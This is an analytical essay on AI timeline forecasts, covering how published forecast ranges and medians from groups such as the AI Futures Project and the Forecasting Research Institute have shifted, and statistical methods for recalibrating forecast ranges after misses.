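In August 2026 the group changed the question it was forecasting. It now assumes that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. Its earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, although some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed there would be none. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance to a slowdown that would delay the milestone by five years, leaving it out moves the mean 1.5 years earlier, a shift the same size as the whole April revision. It also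 narrows the range, because the forecast no longer has to cover both cases. Comparisons between the April and August forecasts therefore need care, especially because not all the forecasters seem to have changed their assumptions.

### What happened to the widths

The group and its collaborators have published 80% ranges in words or figures on a few occasions.

| Published | Forecast | Milestone | Median | 80% range | Width in years |
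|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland's time-horizon model | Superhuman coder | 2027 | 2025 to 2039 | 14 |
| May 2025 | The same model, revised | Superhuman coder | 2029 | 2026 to 2052 | 26 |
| April 2025 | Lifland's own view | Superhuman coder | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 | More than 24 |
| April 2025 | Jurkovic's own view | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 | 14 |
| April 2025 | Three forecasters at FutureSearch | Superhuman coder | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 | More than 23 |
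| December 2025 | Lifland's own view | Automated coder | Mid-2032 | Mid-2027 to 2085 | About 58 |
| Early 2026 | Kokotajlo's own view | Top-expert-level AI | 2030 | 2027 to after 2050 | More than 23 |

The first two rows are the easiest to compare because the forecaster and the milestone are the same. The range nearly doubled in width when the median moved two years later. But the wait until the median also roughly doubled, from about two years to four, and in both forecasts the late end of the range was about six and a half times as far away as the median. The uncertainty in Lifland's model therefore stayed about the same relative to the wait. This happens when a forecaster computes a date from a growth rate and then lowers the rate.

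His own forecasts are harder to compare, partly because the milestone changed from the superhuman coder to the slightly easier automated coder. He first published 2050 as the late end of his range, then changed it four days later to "after 2050", which could mean 2051 or 2100. By December he was giving 2085. This makes the range look much wider, but his April forecast may already have included much of that later tail.

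Both forecasters widened the rebuilt model's range before publishing it as their own view. Lifland moved the late end from 2062 to 2085 and the median from late 2030 to mid-2032. Kokotajlo moved every date back a year and then added probability at both ends, giving a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI even in 2050. His range in the table, from a few months later, leaves at least a 10% chance of a date after 2050. He may have raised the probability of late dates further, or the two figures may refer to different milestones.

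In August 2026, Brendan Halstead lowered the model's probability of an automated coder from 70% to 60% by January 2030, and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035. These modest-looking changes roughly double the width of the 80% range, if both distributions are bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale and the wait is counted from August 2026. The model's range runs from around the end of 2026 to the start of 2035, about 8 years, while Halstead's runs from around the end of 2026 to about 2043, or 16 years. His median is only about six months later than the model's, so nearly all of the change is in the late tail.

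He was correcting a model's output, not a forecast he had published, so this isn't evidence of how his own uncertainty changed over time. Kokotajlo adjusted the same model in the same month but instead made his forecast slightly narrower, because his three methods agreed.

The width of the group's forecast ranges can't be tracked for most of its history. The clarifying post lists 24 dated medians for the two men. Two of them, from Lifland in 2021 and 2022, come with another percentile, and three more point to a full distribution. The remaining 19 give only a central estimate or, for Kokotajlo's first two, a single probability. The group now publishes full distributions on its website, so changes in width should be easier to track from here on.

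### How a most likely year became a median

Having few published medians and ranges caused problems when newspapers reported on the rebuilt model. The *AI 2027* scenario has AI systems overtaking people in 2027, and many readers took that year as the team's central forecast. In *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Lifland told Filan (2026) that the timeline had matched Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by publication, but rewriting the scenario around a later year would have taken a lot of work, and everyone on the team still considered 2027 close to the most likely year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a co-author with a later median, suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" one.

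Forecasts of AI milestones usually have a long late tail, which puts the median after the mode, the most likely year. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, describes Kokotajlo's distribution from early 2026. The distribution peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that the milestone will have arrived by then, and his median is 2030.

According to the AI Futures Project, the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the old mode with the new model's result at median inputs. The Post also compared it with Kokotajlo's new medians. For Kokotajlo's AGI forecast, the choice of comparison matters a good deal:

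| Comparison, April 2025 to early 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---|
| Old mode (2027) to new mode (2028) | About 1 year |
| Old median (2028) to new median (December 2030) | About 2.5 years |
| Old mode (2027) to new median (December 2030) | About 3.5 years |

The last row overstates the change because part of the gap already existed in April 2025. Some of the articles also reported the default date on the group's website as Kokotajlo's, though it came from Lifland's longer estimates.

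The forecasters accept some blame because they hadn't reported their old medians or new mode very prominently. They have since made Kokotajlo's estimates the default on the site. In the comments on *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, they said they had written to each publication and that only one had replied, denying any mistake in its article. An 80% range next to the year would probably have prevented much of the confusion, because readers wouldn't take "2027, or possibly after 2050" as a confident prediction of 2027.

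### A panel that agreed more

The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people the same question in summer 2025 and spring 2026, which gives its panel one advantage over the AI Futures record. The question was how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, measured on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Each person spread 100% probability over the levels.

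The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) who took part both times.

| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' average expected level | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters' average expected level | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Experts who thought level 8 most likely | 38% | 53% |

Among superforecasters, the most common choice of most likely level rose from 7 to 8. The general public hardly moved, from 7.18 to 7.25.

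The share of experts who chose level 8 as most likely rose from 38% in 2025 to 53% in 2026, but this doesn't show that individual experts became more certain. An expert who gave level 7 a 36% chance and level 8 a 34% chance in 2025 could have swapped the two figures in 2026, which would change their most likely level but leave the spread of their forecast almost the same. If 15% of the experts did this, it would account for the whole rise. Experts still seemed quite uncertain in 2026. On average, they gave level 8 only a 35% chance, level 9 a 24% chance and level 10 an 11% chance, which leaves 30% for level 7 and below.

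Many individual forecasts changed much more than the averages did. About 15% of the 264 forecasters raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one. If the changes were roughly bell-shaped, their standard deviation was about 0.9 levels, so the average squared change was about 0.8.

That is a surprising amount for nine months. By the movement theorem, a person's squared revisions from 2025 until the outcome is known should add up, on average, to the variance of their first forecast. The experts' pooled distribution in 2026 had a variance of about 1.3, which includes the disagreement between them. If each expert's own uncertainty makes up about half of that variance, as on the panel's other questions, the experts moved about as much in nine months as they should have in 15 years.

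The members may have overreacted to the year's news, but noise is a more likely explanation. The levels are loosely defined, and someone who answers twice will give somewhat different answers even without new evidence. Noise with a standard deviation of half a level in each survey would account for more than half of the movement. The institute's summary gives only means and most likely levels, which don't show whether anyone's range narrowed. The institute has the full probabilities, so it could check this by calculating the spread of each member's distribution in both surveys.

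### Metaculus and the surveys of researchers

The average Metaculus forecast of the time until AGI also fell, from about 50 years to about 5 within five years, according to a chart Ord reproduces from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Allowing for the five years that had passed, the forecast date moved about 40 years earlier. By December 2025, an aggregate of Metaculus and Manifold forecasts gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030.

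A range in years would have narrowed greatly over that period even if forecasters had become no more certain relative to the length of the wait. For example, a range from half the central wait to twice that wait covers 25 to 100 years when the centre is 50 years away, but 2.5 to 10 years when the centre is 5 years away, so its width drops from 75 years to 7.5. A reader would need the crowd's quartiles at both dates to tell whether its range had narrowed by more than this. The current community distribution that Ord shows is still very broad. The crowd's membership also changes, and people with short timelines may have joined as AI attracted more attention.

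Forecasts in the AI Impacts survey of researchers also moved earlier between 2022 and 2023. Ord estimates that the expected wait fell by about 30% in that year. The earlier method of combining the answers gave a 2023 median of 2047 for all tasks, so the 2022 median was probably in the late 2050s. That change is much smaller than the gap of more than 60 years between the 2023 medians for tasks and for occupations.

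These forecasts stayed wide. By the same method, the middle 60% of the 2023 distribution for all tasks spans 79 years. Without the same percentiles for 2022, we can't tell whether the range narrowed in proportion to the fall in the median, narrowed less, or didn't narrow at all. In Epoch AI's 2023 collection of leading forecasts, which Ord also reproduces, every 80% range spans at least 50 years.

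### Does lasting disagreement call for a broad range?

Ord argues that nearly everyone should hold a broad distribution over AI timelines, for two reasons. First, well-informed people have disagreed about timelines for years, and someone with a narrow range must assume that almost none of the people who disagree with them see the matter more clearly, when among equals about half should. Second, many of the experts have broad distributions themselves, including those known for expecting AGI soon.

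Kokotajlo is his main example. Ord breaks down Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential term, with a 28% chance in the current term, 35% in the next and 13% in the one after. His 50% range therefore runs from roughly late 2028 to late 2036. At 8 years, it is much narrower than the 26-year range from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. But the late end is about four times as far away as the early end, compared with about three times for the panel, so Kokotajlo is not the more certain of the two in proportion to the wait. (The panel's figure leaves out dates after 2100 and uses a different definition of AGI, so the comparison is rough.)

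Ord suggests that mixing the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil is a reasonable way to form a forecast. Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has long expected slower progress. Ord himself forecasts when there will be AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific progress. His median is 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away.

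Most readers who replied accepted the case for wide forecast ranges but disagreed about how much difference it makes. One gave a 25% chance that AI research and development would be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. Taking account of other experts' views made this reader's distribution only a bit wider and its median only a bit later, because it also raised the probability of very early dates. The same reader usually publishes forecasts that defer less to others, so that forecasters don't adopt each other's views and then count the agreement as evidence. This precaution is sensible, but it makes the published range narrower than the one the forecaster would act on.

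Another commenter objected to Ord's milestone because AI that could take over, AI that leaves half of all people permanently unemployable and AI that doubles the rate of technological progress might arrive many years apart. The commenter added that people could argue for years about whether each had happened. Ord agreed that his definition is vague but said that more precise definitions miss what matters. A forecast for automating 99% of remote jobs, for example, depends on how hard it is to automate the last 1%, which the law might require a person to do. Some of the width of a forecast range like Ord's must therefore come from doubt about what counts as reaching the milestone, and evidence about AI progress won't remove that doubt.

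Ord is right that an outsider who can't tell which expert is correct should hold a range that covers most of their forecasts. His argument is weaker as advice to the experts, because a mixture of well-calibrated forecasts is too wide, and someone with good reasons to reject a particular forecast shouldn't give it equal weight. Ord's argument also implies that ranges should narrow when disagreement shrinks for good reasons. Since 2023, Kokotajlo's distribution has moved later and Erdil's has moved earlier. If two equally weighted forecasts move from 16 years apart to 8, the variance due to their disagreement falls from 64 to 16. Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians have also converged, from 31 years apart in 2021 to about 4 in 2026. But the two work together and now use the same model, so their agreement gives others little reason to narrow their ranges.

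## What should a forecaster change after ranges have missed?

Some AI forecasts have now resolved, and the outcomes fell outside many of the published ranges. A range can miss because its centre is in the wrong place or because it is too narrow. These faults need different corrections, and a forecaster can't tell them apart by counting misses.

### How AI ranges have held up

The most detailed record comes from an AI Digest survey, reported in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* The survey asked 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals with short timelines, to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Respondents could add an 80% range to each forecast, and between a third and two fifths of them did.

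| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Share of 80% ranges that held the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
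| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The seven shares average 77%, close to the stated 80%. Epoch AI raised the OSWorld outcome from 66.3% after publication, so that share may have been calculated from the older figure. The roughly 900 ranges concern only seven outcomes, and the average has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, based on how much the shares differ between questions. The error would be larger if one cause drove several of the outcomes.

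Other groups did worse. The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and domain experts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the average probabilities for four AI outcomes, all of which happened.

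| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

An 80% range normally leaves a 10% chance that the outcome will land above its upper end. If these figures are the chances of progress at least as fast as what happened, 80% ranges based on the superforecasters' average probabilities would have missed three of the four outcomes, while ranges based on the experts' probabilities would have missed only the olympiad result.

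The institute's later panel was also surprised. In a survey that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, which the institute treats as a minimum for the 2026 result. One reader pointed out that 33% was five problems out of 15. A model with a true success rate of 20% would solve at least five about 16% of the time, so the score is weaker evidence of the model's ability than of the published record.

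Progress also nearly overtook the panel's spring 2026 forecast that METR's longest 80% time horizon would be 3.4 hours at the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.5 hours among superforecasters and 3 hours among the public. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, Claude Mythos Preview reached 3 hours 6 minutes while the survey was still open, so almost nine tenths of the growth that experts expected by December, measured in doublings, had already happened. Mythos's 80% horizon was at most a fifth of its 50% horizon. If the 50% record is now near 40 hours, as the second-hand reports from November suggest, the same ratio would put the 80% record at up to 8 hours. The institute's post gives no ranges for this question, so readers can't tell how many individual forecasts allowed for an 80% horizon that long.

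Two older records rest on very few questions. Hypermind, a forecasting platform, published predictive distributions for scores on MATH and MMLU in August 2022. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that the MATH result fell within its range and the MMLU result fell far outside its range, and that both had fallen outside their ranges the year before. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that the 90% ranges of 352 experts surveyed in 2016 had been wrong only once, on when AI would beat people at the video game Angry Birds. The article also gives a reason to doubt that record, based on the answers to a second survey in 2022.

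#### Ranges that can't all be right

People can sometimes tell that ranges are too narrow before any outcome is known. Carlini's *AI forecasting retrospective* (2025) analysed the 90% ranges that readers of his website gave on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. One question was what share of participants in a programming contest the best AI system would outscore. The ranges for it were so narrow and so scattered that at least half of them will miss, whatever the answer turns out to be.

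If each reader's range had a 90% chance of containing the answer, on average 90% of the ranges would contain it. At most half can contain it, so at most five ninths of the readers can have given a true 90% range. Carlini found similar overconfidence across the other questions. He can't yet tell which readers were wrong, or whether a particular reader needs a wider range or a different centre.

### Is the centre wrong, or the width?

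Suppose two forecasters have each published many 80% ranges, and only 50% of the outcomes fell inside each forecaster's ranges. The first forecaster's ranges have the right width, but their centres are 1.27 standard deviations too low. The second forecaster's ranges are centred correctly on average but are about half as wide as they should be. Assuming normal errors, 99% of the first forecaster's misses will be above the range, while the second forecaster's will be split evenly between above and below.

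The first forecaster should move the centre up and keep the width. Widening the ranges by 65% would also bring coverage to 80%, but the ranges would then extend far below any likely outcome. When misses fall mostly on one side, a forecaster should therefore move the centre before changing the width. If nine out of ten outcomes land above the median, the centre is probably too low, even if every outcome is inside its range.

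The clearest AI example of the second fault is a set of 16 early numeric questions about AI on Metaculus, where the outcome fell inside the crowd's 50% range only twice. Eight outcomes suggested faster progress than predicted and eight suggested slower. If the ranges had been calibrated and the questions independent, the chance of two or fewer hits would have been about 0.2%. Even so, Metaculus reports that its AI forecasts robustly beat naive baselines.

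The tournament looks more like the first fault. On a bell-shaped distribution, an outcome given a 9.3% chance lies 1.3 standard deviations above the centre. The four AI outcomes averaged 1.4 standard deviations above the superforecasters' centres and 0.7 above the experts'. But all four depended on how fast language models improved between 2022 and 2025, so one unexpectedly fast period could have put them all above the centre, even if the centre had been a fair estimate in 2022. Establishing a lasting bias would require misses in the same direction in several separate periods. The panel's underestimates in late 2025 and spring 2026 add to the case for a lasting bias, but the mixed errors in the AI Digest survey do not.

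A correction learned on AI benchmarks may not suit other questions. The tournament's forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Expecting faster progress in every technology because of the AI results would have made these forecasts worse.

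Sometimes a forecaster can find out why the centre of a range was wrong. The revenue question in the 2025 survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year the total was about $6.4 billion. If respondents had applied the same growth to the later figure, their median would have been about $22 billion instead of $16 billion, which would have removed nearly half of the miss, measured in doublings. The rest of the miss arose because revenue grew 4.8 times in a year, while many respondents were extrapolating growth of two to three times. Only this second part is a reason to expect faster growth next time.

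#### When the forecasts swing too far

The centres of forecast ranges can cause misses even when their errors average zero. Dirkson and Buehner (2025) studied weather ensembles, sets of simulations whose spread indicates how uncertain the forecast is, in *Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability?* In one artificial case, the true value varied around its long-run average with a variance of 1, but the simulated values moved twice as far from that average.

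By their formulas, the variance within each ensemble was 0.4, while the squared error of the ensemble's mean averaged about 1. An 80% range would have covered about 58% of outcomes, so the forecasts looked too narrow. Multiplying the width by 1.6 would have fixed the coverage. Dirkson and Buehner instead halved every simulation's distance from the long-run average. That reduced both the squared error and the variance to 0.1, so the forecasts became reliable with ranges half as wide as before and about a third as wide as widening alone would have produced.

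Forecasters who overreact to news have the same fault. Before OpenAI announced its o3 model, the median forecast on the FrontierMath question was around 30% below the eventual outcome. Afterwards, it was around 10% too high. Respondents were also updating on OpenAI's own figure of about 25% for o3, but the highest score in Epoch AI's evaluations was closer to 19%. To check for overreaction, a forecaster can compare past errors with how far each forecast departed from the long-run trend. If outcomes fall short of the bold forecasts and exceed the cautious ones, the forecasts should move less. The forecaster should make this correction before measuring how wide the ranges need to be.

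### How much wider?

Suppose the errors centre on zero, but 80% ranges have covered only 50% of outcomes. For normal errors, a range that covers 80% of outcomes extends 1.28 standard deviations to each side, and one that covers 50% extends 0.67. The forecaster should therefore multiply the width of future ranges by 1.28 / 0.67, or about 1.9.

| Coverage of past "80%" ranges | Multiply the width by |
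|---|---|
| 90% | 0.78 |
| 80% | 1 |
| 70% | 1.24 |
| 60% | 1.52 |
| 50% | 1.90 |
| 40% | 2.44 |

For a growing quantity such as the time horizon, the factor multiplies the range's width in doublings. The range for the earlier forecast, centred on 4 hours, would widen from 1.6 to 9.7 hours to 0.74 to 22 hours. If extreme errors are more common than under a normal distribution, the factor for 50% coverage is slightly larger, about 2.1 for a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom.

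The table makes the repair look more exact than it is. If a forecaster's 80% ranges are calibrated and independent, five or fewer hits in ten have a 3% chance. That seems to be good evidence of a fault, but if the same events decide several outcomes, bad luck becomes a much better explanation:

| How the ten outcomes are linked | Chance of five or fewer hits, with true coverage of 80% |
|---|---|
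| Independent | 3% |
| Five pairs, each of which hits or misses together | 6% |
| Two groups of five, each of which hits or misses together | 36% |

Ten benchmark forecasts for the same December can easily resemble the last row because they amount to only a few independent observations. Even if the ten outcomes were independent, five hits would give a 95% confidence interval for true coverage of 19% to 81%. The corresponding widening factors run from about 5 down to 1.

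The sizes of the errors help more than the count of hits. For normal errors, a forecaster who records only hits and misses needs about 2.7 times as many outcomes to estimate the factor equally well. With so few outcomes, the forecaster should also give some weight to the width chosen originally. If that width deserves as much weight as ten outcomes, and ten new errors have an average square 3.6 times the stated variance, the revised variance is

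(10 × 1 + 10 × 3.6) / 20 = 2.3

times the old one. The range then becomes 1.5 times as wide instead of 1.9. The weight has to be an honest one, since the finance chiefs who made only a quarter of the necessary correction may have trusted their first ranges too much.

### Scoring a range on its width and its misses

A forecaster could reach 80% coverage by publishing four absurdly wide ranges for every absurdly narrow one. The interval score prevents this by charging for width as well as misses. Mariya (2026), in *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Weather Forecasting*, uses it to compare ways of building ranges for temperature forecasts. For a range with a stated probability of 1 − α, it is

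score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome falls outside

and lower scores are better. For an 80% range, α is 0.2, so each unit of distance outside costs ten. A range 2.6 doublings wide scores 2.6 if the outcome falls inside, and 7.6 if the outcome is half a doubling beyond either end.

Because of the factor of ten, forecasters get the best expected score by placing the ends of the range at their actual 10th and 90th percentiles. Moving the upper end out by a small amount adds that amount to the width, but reduces the penalty by ten times as much if the outcome lies beyond it. The move therefore improves the expected score only if the chance of an outcome beyond the upper end is above 10%. The same reasoning applies at the lower end.

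The score also separates the two forecasters from before. The figures below assume normal errors and measure everything in true standard deviations.

| Range | Coverage | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Right centre and right width | 80% | 3.5 |
| Right centre, about half the right width | 50% | 4.3 |
| Right width, centre 1.27 too low | 50% | 6.5 |
| Centre 1.27 too low, range widened by 65% | 80% | 5.3 |

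Widening the misplaced range restores its coverage, but its score remains worse than that of the narrow range with the right centre.

One or two outcomes are too few to rank forecasters reliably. The right range needs about 38 independent outcomes to outscore the narrow one by two standard errors. Forecasters should score time-horizon forecasts in doublings rather than hours.

### Adjusting after every outcome

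Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, automates the width repair. It adjusts a range after each outcome and doesn't require errors to be normal. In the version that Mariya tested, an 80% range works as follows:

1. Collect the absolute errors of past forecasts. The first range extends to each side of the centre by the 80th percentile of those errors, which aims for a miss rate of 20%.
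2. After a hit, raise the target miss rate by a small step, γ × 0.2. With γ at 0.02, it goes from 20% to 20.4%, so the next range is slightly narrower.
3. After a miss, lower the target by γ × 0.8, from 20% to 18.4%. The next range then uses the 81.6th percentile of past errors.
4. Repeat whenever an outcome arrives.

A miss moves the target four times as far as a hit does, and in the opposite direction, so the steps cancel when one outcome in five is a miss. Wu and Griffin note that this keeps long-run coverage at the intended level even when the process behind the outcomes changes.

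The difficulty for AI forecasts is that this adjustment works only over the long run. Suppose errors suddenly become 1.9 times as large, which lowers coverage from 80% to 50%. After ten outcomes with five misses, the target miss rate falls from 20% to 14%, which widens the range by only 15% if the stored errors are normal. Restoring 80% coverage would require a target of about 1.5%, which takes at least 30 outcomes to reach at this step size. Larger steps would react faster, but with γ at 0.1, three misses in a row would push the target below zero, which no finite range can meet. Mariya's version caps the range at the largest past error.

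Mariya had 1,086 daily forecasts to work with and waited at most ten days for an outcome. Someone who forecasts a benchmark once a year gets only one outcome a year. If each forecast is for three years ahead, the forecaster will publish two more before learning whether the first one missed. The outcome of an AGI forecast may not be known for decades, and forecasters can't use the interval score to rank AGI forecasts until they know the date AGI arrived.

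Forecasters can gather outcomes faster by asking many short-range questions, but the ranges tend to miss together. In Mariya's data, the share of locations whose temperature fell inside the range varied from day to day, with roughly 3 to 10 times the variance that independent errors would produce. Most of this came from days with large errors across much of the globe. A surprising model release could likewise cause many benchmark forecasts to miss at once. The Forecasting Research Institute's report on the tournament also found no correlation between accuracy on its short-range questions and views about long-term risk, so a good record on benchmarks doesn't show whose central date for AGI to trust.

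Adaptive conformal inference also leaves the centre where it is, so it would widen a biased forecast. Wu and Griffin instead relabel every percentile of the predictive distribution. If 40% of past outcomes exceeded the forecaster's stated 90th percentile, the value the forecaster gives as the 90th percentile becomes the 60th. This can correct both the centre and the width, but it needs a long record, which few AI forecasters have. Most will have to settle for rough estimates of how far to shift the range and by what factor to change its width.

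### Correct the old range, then add the new evidence

A forecaster may learn that past ranges were too narrow just as a new result gives a reason to narrow the current one. Widening comes first, because the corrected width determines how much weight the new result deserves.

In the earlier time-horizon example, the forecast was 4 hours and the evaluation result was 16 hours, each with a stated variance of 1. Suppose the forecaster's record on similar questions justifies multiplying the forecast's standard deviation by 1.9, which raises its variance to 3.6.

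| Procedure | Weight on the evaluation | New centre | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update without any correction | 50% | 8 hours | 4.3 to 15 hours |
| Correct, then update | 78% | 11.8 hours | 5.4 to 26 hours |
| Update, then multiply the width by 1.9 | 50% | 8 hours | 2.4 to 26 hours |

The corrected forecast narrows from 4.9 doublings to 2.3 when the evaluation arrives, but is still wider than the uncorrected one. The forecaster who updates before correcting gives the evaluation too little weight and then makes the range about 50% too wide, so it covers about 89% of outcomes.

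This example assumes that only the forecast's own uncertainty was too small. If the forecaster had also understated the evaluation's error by a factor of 1.9, both variances would rise to 3.6 and the evaluation would keep its weight of 50%. The last row of the table would then be correct. A forecaster should therefore check whether earlier misses came from understating the forecast's own uncertainty or from trusting measurements too much.

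A forecaster should also correct the centre before updating on the evaluation. If past centres were half a doubling too low, the starting point becomes 5.7 hours instead of 4. If the forecast and the evaluation each have a variance of 1, the update then moves the forecast to 9.5 hours. Adding the half doubling after the update would give 11.3 hours, because it would also raise the evaluation's contribution, which didn't share the bias.

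The forecaster should count each miss only once. If a surprising model has already led the forecaster to raise the estimated noise around the trend, the range is already wider. Counting that model again in the widening factor would widen the range twice for one surprise.
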